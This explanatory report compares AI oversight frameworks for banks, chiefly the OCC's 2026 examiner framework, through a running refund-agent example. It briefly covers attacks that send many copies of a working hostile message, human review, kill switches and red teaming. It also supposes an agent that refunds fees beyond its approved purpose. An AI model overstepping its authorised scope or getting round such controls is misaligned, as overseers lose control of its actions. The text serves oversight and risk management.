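On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls super intelligence, as the September order requires. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), it is the first framework from a federal bank regulator specifically for AI. It is meant for examiners, the OCC employees who inspect banks.

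The OCC's framework sets no new requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. Under the framework, examiners should treat AI as something that can change a bank's existing risks, such as fraud or bad loans, rather than as a separate category of risk.

The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The last column applies them to the refund agent:

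| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | Defined purpose and permitted use | A written list of the fees it may refund |
| Risk | What follows from a wrong output or action | Risk classification and criticality assessment | $6,000 in one attack, or $20 million with the old login |
| Control | What prevents wrong actions | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | The payment service and the narrow credential |
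| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for it | Governance and accountability, human review, performance monitoring, reporting | The risk owner and the monthly count of undeserved refunds |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and carry on | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | The off switch, version 6, and employees who can process refunds |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | The validator's tests and the audit of her work |

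(Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, so the table has eighteen entries for sixteen components.)

An agent's approved purpose matters even when its actions do no harm. Suppose the bank approved the agent only for account fees, and it refunds a mortgage late fee that a human employee would also have refunded. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reports that examiners may treat such an action as a control failure even though the result looks reasonable. The reasoning is sound, because an agent that exceeds its limits harmlessly once could later exceed them in a way that costs the bank money. The bank can detect such actions only if it wrote down the limits in advance and logged what the agent did.

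The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the agent and can step in. Both need enough information, authority and time. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies of a working message arrive in a day and the payment service holds 990 of them for an employee. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 33 hours. An employee who had to finish by the evening could only click "approve" or "refuse" without reading them, and the OCC warns against such nominal review. The bank would do better to refuse all 990 until somebody finds the cause.

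A human on the loop has a different problem, which is noticing fraud too late. A fraudster can use up the $2,000 cap in minutes, long before an employee who checks the screen once an hour notices. The cap makes this delay acceptable for refunds. Without a cap, the employee would have little practical ability to intervene.

The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if it gives different answers to the same input or if its supplier changes it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists red teaming and LLM judges among the framework's methods, along with controls such as least privilege, rate limits and kill switches. The framework therefore covers more engineering than SR 26-2 does, but it sets no confidence level or maximum failure rate. An examiner could learn that a bank had used an LLM judge without asking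 how many false alarms the judge raised.

The framework pays close attention to suppliers, including indirect ones. If the bank buys software that runs on another company's model, the bank is accountable for what the model does even though it has no contract with that company. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* also notes that a supplier can add AI to an existing product without the bank realising how its risks have changed. An inventory that lists only the products the bank bought as AI would miss these additions.

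### Which tier is the refund agent in?

The framework ends with four illustrative risk tiers. An examiner considers seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well people can explain the system's outputs, and where the system came from. Technical sophistication is not one of them. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based program allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

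The same language model could therefore fall into any tier, depending on what the bank connects it to:

| What the model does | Likely tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers employees' questions about fee rules, with no customer data | 4, low | It takes no action and sees nothing sensitive |
| Summarises documents for an employee who makes every decision | 3, moderate | A person must act on its output, and mistakes are reversible |
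| Refunds up to $200 under the daily cap, as version 7 does | 2, high, or 1, critical | It moves money by itself, but in small amounts |
| Refunds any amount, with a login that opens every account | 1, critical | The possible harm is large and hard to undo |

Version 7 is a borderline case for tier 1. The OCC gives "autonomous payment agent" as an example of that tier, and version 7 makes payments without asking anyone. But the tier 1 profile also includes high impact and little or no reversibility. The bank can lose at most $2,000 a day without an employee's approval, and it may be able to take a wrong refund back from the customer's account. Two examiners could reasonably disagree, because there is no scoring formula to settle the question.

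The disagreement has limited consequences because the OCC doesn't attach fixed controls to a tier, such as 3,000 test attacks or a second validator for tier 1. The tier determines an agent's controls only if the bank sets its own rules, for example by requiring every tier 1 agent to have its main limits in ordinary code and every tier 2 agent to pass a measured-rate test.

The tiers rightly reflect changes in permissions. If a developer gives version 7 the old login back, the agent moves clearly into tier 1, even though the model's test results stay the same.

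An examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which the bank then has to correct. Crowell & Moring explain that departing from the framework is not enough to justify an MRA. Under a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC must find an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. A login that exposed the bank to a $20 million leak might justify an MRA even before anyone used it, but an untested message filter probably would not if the payment service capped the losses.

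Existing law applies at every tier. If the agent invents a fee or misstates an interest rate, consumer protection law treats the statement as the bank's own. For many banks, this legal exposure is likely to be a stronger incentive than the framework.

### Two standards and one law

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223 on baseline security for AI models and systems at the end of 2025. Its 13 principles cover secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, which is close to the sequence the bank followed. It assigns duties to developers, the operators who put a system into use, and the people who control its data. Developers have to test a system's security before releasing it, and the standard recommends independent testers, but it sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Organisations can use it now, and it is voluntary unless a contract or law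 makes it binding.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI. It too is voluntary. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it, which may help buyers compare suppliers. The certificate shows that a supplier has a working process for managing risk, but not that the supplier's agent would refuse an undeserved refund, because the supplier chooses what to measure and what result is good enough.

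Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the three frameworks that is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be resilient against outsiders who try to change the systems' use or outputs. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metric the provider used. The article doesn't require an attack success rate or a confidence bound.

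In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, Article 15 probably wouldn't cover the refund agent, because refunding bank fees isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so a European bank that let the same agent decide on overdrafts would have to comply.

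### The frameworks compared

The table adds two research proposals from earlier in the bank's story, SecMLOps and the rule-based assessment by Huang and colleagues.

| Framework | Roles | Engineering controls | Measured rates with uncertainty | How a decision follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMLOps | Eight, with duties at each stage | Yes | An example limit on lost performance, without an interval | Two roles approve each model version | Research proposal |
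| Rule-based assessment | None | 62 controls | None, only levels from 0 to 3 | Shows which missing control matters, no release rule | Research proposal |
| AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation assigns them | In general terms | Asks for both, sets no values | Asks for a decision to proceed or not, without criteria | Voluntary, final |
| Cyber AI Profile | Through the CSF's outcomes | As outcomes | Sets none | The organisation sets priorities | Preliminary draft |
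| SP 800-53 overlays | Left to the organisation | Yes, in detail | Metrics that the organisation defines | No deployment if the model fails them | Outline only |
| SR 26-2 | Clear duties and effective challenge | Few | Outputs against outcomes, with the bank's own thresholds | Adjust, restrict or rebuild the model | Guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC framework | Accountable people and capable reviewers | Examples | Testing, without rates | Higher tiers may justify stronger controls | For examiners, no new requirements |
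| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Yes | Testing, without rates | Security testing before release | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation must assign them | Some | The organisation chooses its measures | Management reviews the results | Voluntary standard, certifiable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The provider | By type of attack | Declared accuracy, no attack rate | The system must comply before sale | Law, applies from December 2027 |

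The answers in the third column are the weakest. No framework in the table would have led the bank to its requirement of at most 1% with 95% confidence, although several have a place where it could go. The omission is understandable, because a single limit can't suit both a refund agent and a machine that reads X-rays, and methods for testing agents are still changing. But the frameworks could require organisations to state the number of attempts, the attacker's access and an upper bound, without setting the bound for them. An auditor could check for those three entries as easily as for a signed policy.

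Roles and controls are easier to find than measured requirements. The bank could take permissions from the overlays, independent review from SR 26-2 and tiers from the OCC, then write the measured requirements itself. SR 26-2 doesn't cover the refund agent, but it doesn't prohibit a bank from using the same review voluntarily.

### Do organisations that adopt a framework have fewer incidents?

None of these frameworks comes with a study showing that adopters suffer fewer attacks or smaller losses. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC based SR 26-2 on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and NIST is building the overlays from a taxonomy of attacks and comments from practitioners. These are sensible ways to write guidance, but they don't measure its effect. The experiments behind SecMLOps and the rule-based assessment tested defences and scoring rules, not organisations that had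 adopted either framework.

It is too early to know whether the newest frameworks work. The OCC's appeared in November 2026, and NIST hasn't drafted its overlay, so nobody can adopt it yet. SR 11-7 was in force for fifteen years, so researchers could in principle compare banks that followed it closely with banks that did not. But even a clear result would be about loan and pricing models, which nobody sends hostile messages to.

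A study of whether a framework reduces AI incidents would have to be large. If 5% of organisations have a serious incident in a year and the framework cuts that to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group, with and without the framework, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate uses the same formula the validator used to compare two versions of the agent.

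Comparing incident rates between organisations that adopt a framework and those that don't can be misleading. Frameworks ask organisations to log and monitor more, so adopters discover problems that others miss. Suppose a framework halved the true incident rate from 5% to 2.5%. If adopters noticed 80% of their incidents and other organisations noticed 40%, both groups would report a rate of 2%, and the framework would appear to have no effect. Early adopters may also already be more careful than other companies, which would make the framework look more effective than it is. Planting the same test attacks at both kinds of organisation would address the difference in detection. Assigning the framework at random, perhaps to some divisions of a large company before others, would address the difference in carefulness.

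### Paperwork or common duties

Critics say frameworks produce documents instead of security. Bank supervisors have criticized their own past practice in the same way. Tunstall (2025), in *Supporting Community Banks, Comments From Comptroller Gould*, quotes Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, as promising "examiner judgment, not arbitrary checklists". Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* describes past examinations as closer to box-ticking. The higher threshold for issuing matters requiring attention (MRAs) came from the same effort to put financial risk ahead of process.

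The volume of material gives the critics' argument some support. The US Treasury's AI framework for finance has 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. If documenting each one took half a day, a bank that needed them all would spend 115 working days on it. The Treasury sorts the objectives by how far a bank has got with AI, so a beginner can skip many of them. Documenting the rest may still take time that a small security team needs for replacing a dangerous login.

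Documents can also improve while the system stays the same. Huang and colleagues lowered their risk index for five projects just by entering higher control scores, with no improvement in the controls to justify them. The bank's first risk register had the same fault because it included a filter that nobody had tested.

Frameworks can help people work together by giving them a shared vocabulary. The OCC added a glossary of terms such as "prompt injection" and "guardrails" to its framework, which could keep examiners and engineers from misunderstanding each other. A contract that cites a numbered control from a framework is also easier to enforce than one that asks a supplier for "strong security".

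However, the frameworks share less vocabulary than they appear to. Version 7 could be a moderate-impact system on NIST's scale, high or critical on the OCC's, and not high-risk under EU law. All three labels could be correct, because NIST's scale is about the harm from a security breach, the OCC's adds autonomy, and the EU's is based on a list of uses. A bank should therefore record the scale beside every label. The new US term will add to the confusion for a while. An engineer who searches for "COSAiS" or the "Cyber AI Profile" has to know that NIST has renamed both, although the drafts keep the old names.

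Auditable duties are probably the better argument. If the bank had been required to list every identity with its permissions and the reasons for them, someone would have had to write down a reason for the login that opened every account, and no reason existed. That list takes a day or two of paperwork. A duty to "consider the risks of access" would take about as long, but the bank could have met it with a well-written page and left the login in place.
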